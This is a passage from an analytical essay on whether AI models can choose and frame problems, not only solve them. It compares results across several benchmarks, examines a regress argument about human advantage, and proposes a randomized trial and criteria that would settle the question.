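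Neither study asked the agents to find a question worth answering. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI says the slowest part of assembling its set of unsolved mathematics problems was thinking of suitable ones, and that AI systems weren't very good at it. In November, METR's researchers judged that none of the models' ideas for new tests were useful. Models can make an existing problem harder, as BenchEvolver did with coding tasks, but they seem to have much more trouble finding a new kind of problem that matters.

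The results don't simply get worse as models have more to decide:

| Test | What the model decides | Best result without prior knowledge of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | How to carry out detailed instructions | About 85% at least as good as the professional's |
| Remote Labor Index | How to plan, make and check a finished product | 15.8% acceptable |
| TasteVal | Which experiments to run and what they show | 2.3 times the best experts' efficiency |
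| Epoch's training-method task | What method to invent, and how to test it | 15% of the human method's gain |
| TASTE | Which of two research proposals is better | 60% agreement, against 77% for researchers |

Models do much better at choosing experiments than at making animations, even though choosing experiments involves more of what Shipper means by framing. A likely reason is that experiments give quick, clear feedback. It is harder to learn whether a client will like an advertisement or whether a research proposal will prove important. If this explanation is right, models will first learn the kinds of framing where the consequences of a choice soon become clear.

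### A test of framing is also a frame

Each of these tests still sets part of the problem in advance. TasteVal sets the research task, TASTE supplies the two proposals, and ARC-AGI-3's designers choose each game's goal, though they hide it from the player. If Every built the benchmark that Shipper promises, in which a model must decide whether to rewrite an application at all, somebody would still have to choose the application, decide how much the model may know about its users, and define a good decision. Doing well would show that a model can decide about rewrites, but not that it can notice which of a company's many problems deserves attention.

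Every could also test whether a model can choose the problem, but someone would still have to choose the company and decide what counts as a problem. In Every, Shipper says that the gap "reappears one level up". He means that someone framing a problem responds to a whole situation, and any list of what the situation contains is another frame that leaves something out.

This shows that no single test can cover all of framing, but not that some human ability escapes every test. Each test may leave out a decision that the next one includes, so that every decision is eventually tested. To reach the stronger conclusion, Shipper needs a reason to think that people will keep doing better at whatever the latest test leaves out.

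Mazeika and colleagues give a reason to doubt it. Calculators replaced people who did sums for a living, but couldn't do those people's next jobs because calculators have no general abilities. An AI that could do all of today's remote work without having merely practised for the test would probably have many of the abilities people use to learn new work, so it could take on new jobs as they appeared. This argument assumes that the AI hasn't merely practised for the test, which a score on the Remote Labor Index can't establish by itself.

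The other side of the dispute can also accept that something always escapes and ask how much work it would leave for people. Suppose a team spends 100 hours a month rewriting software, 10 hours deciding how to do the rewrites, and one hour deciding which ones to do. If models take over the first two jobs, the team has one of its 111 hours of work left. It would need 111 times as many rewrites to stay as busy as before.

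Shipper expects cheap rewriting to cause an explosion in demand, so he could accept this arithmetic and argue that the growth will come. He could also say that the remaining hour is worth far more than the others, because a bad choice wastes everything that follows. Both replies are reasonable, but they depend on how demand and pay will change. The regress doesn't support either one, because it would be equally true if the last hour shrank to a minute.

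### Measuring the outcome instead

Researchers can avoid much of the regress by testing the results of a choice of problem, without defining a good choice in advance. A company with many broken products could let experts decide what to do about half of them, chosen at random, and let a model decide about the rest. The same engineers would carry out all the decisions, using the same tools. After six months, people who didn't know who had made each decision would check whether each product worked and whether customers were still using it.

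The company would still have chosen the goal, which Shipper could call one more frame. Senior engineers usually work towards an employer's goals too, so a test of whether a model could replace them doesn't have to include choosing those goals.

Such a trial would need about 90 products in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 50% to 70%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Few companies have 180 broken products. Several companies could pool theirs, but the model would be at least six months old by the time the results came in.

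### What would change each side's mind

Shipper says he would give up his argument if a model pursued its own ends, but that wouldn't show how well an obedient model chooses problems. To make his prediction about experts testable, he would need another condition, such as models choosing problems as well as experts when given the same goal and information. He already expects models to master old kinds of problems, so they would have to match experts soon after each new kind appeared, before anyone had collected examples to train them on. If that happened several times in a row, and companies that relied on the models did no worse than others, the claim that experts stay ahead would have little support.

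People who expect the leftover to stop mattering should also say what would prove them wrong. One sign would be if models reached 95% with full prompts but, over several generations, kept losing 20 points more than human newcomers when prompts were short. That would mean better execution was not bringing better framing. Another sign would be if expert hours per finished project stopped falling even though models did more of the work. Burnham's simpler check is whether someone can spend half a day trying and failing to get a model to do something useful. If so, there is material for a new benchmark. If those failures became rare everywhere except in choosing what to work on, and stayed common there for years, Shipper would have been right about where the human advantage lies.
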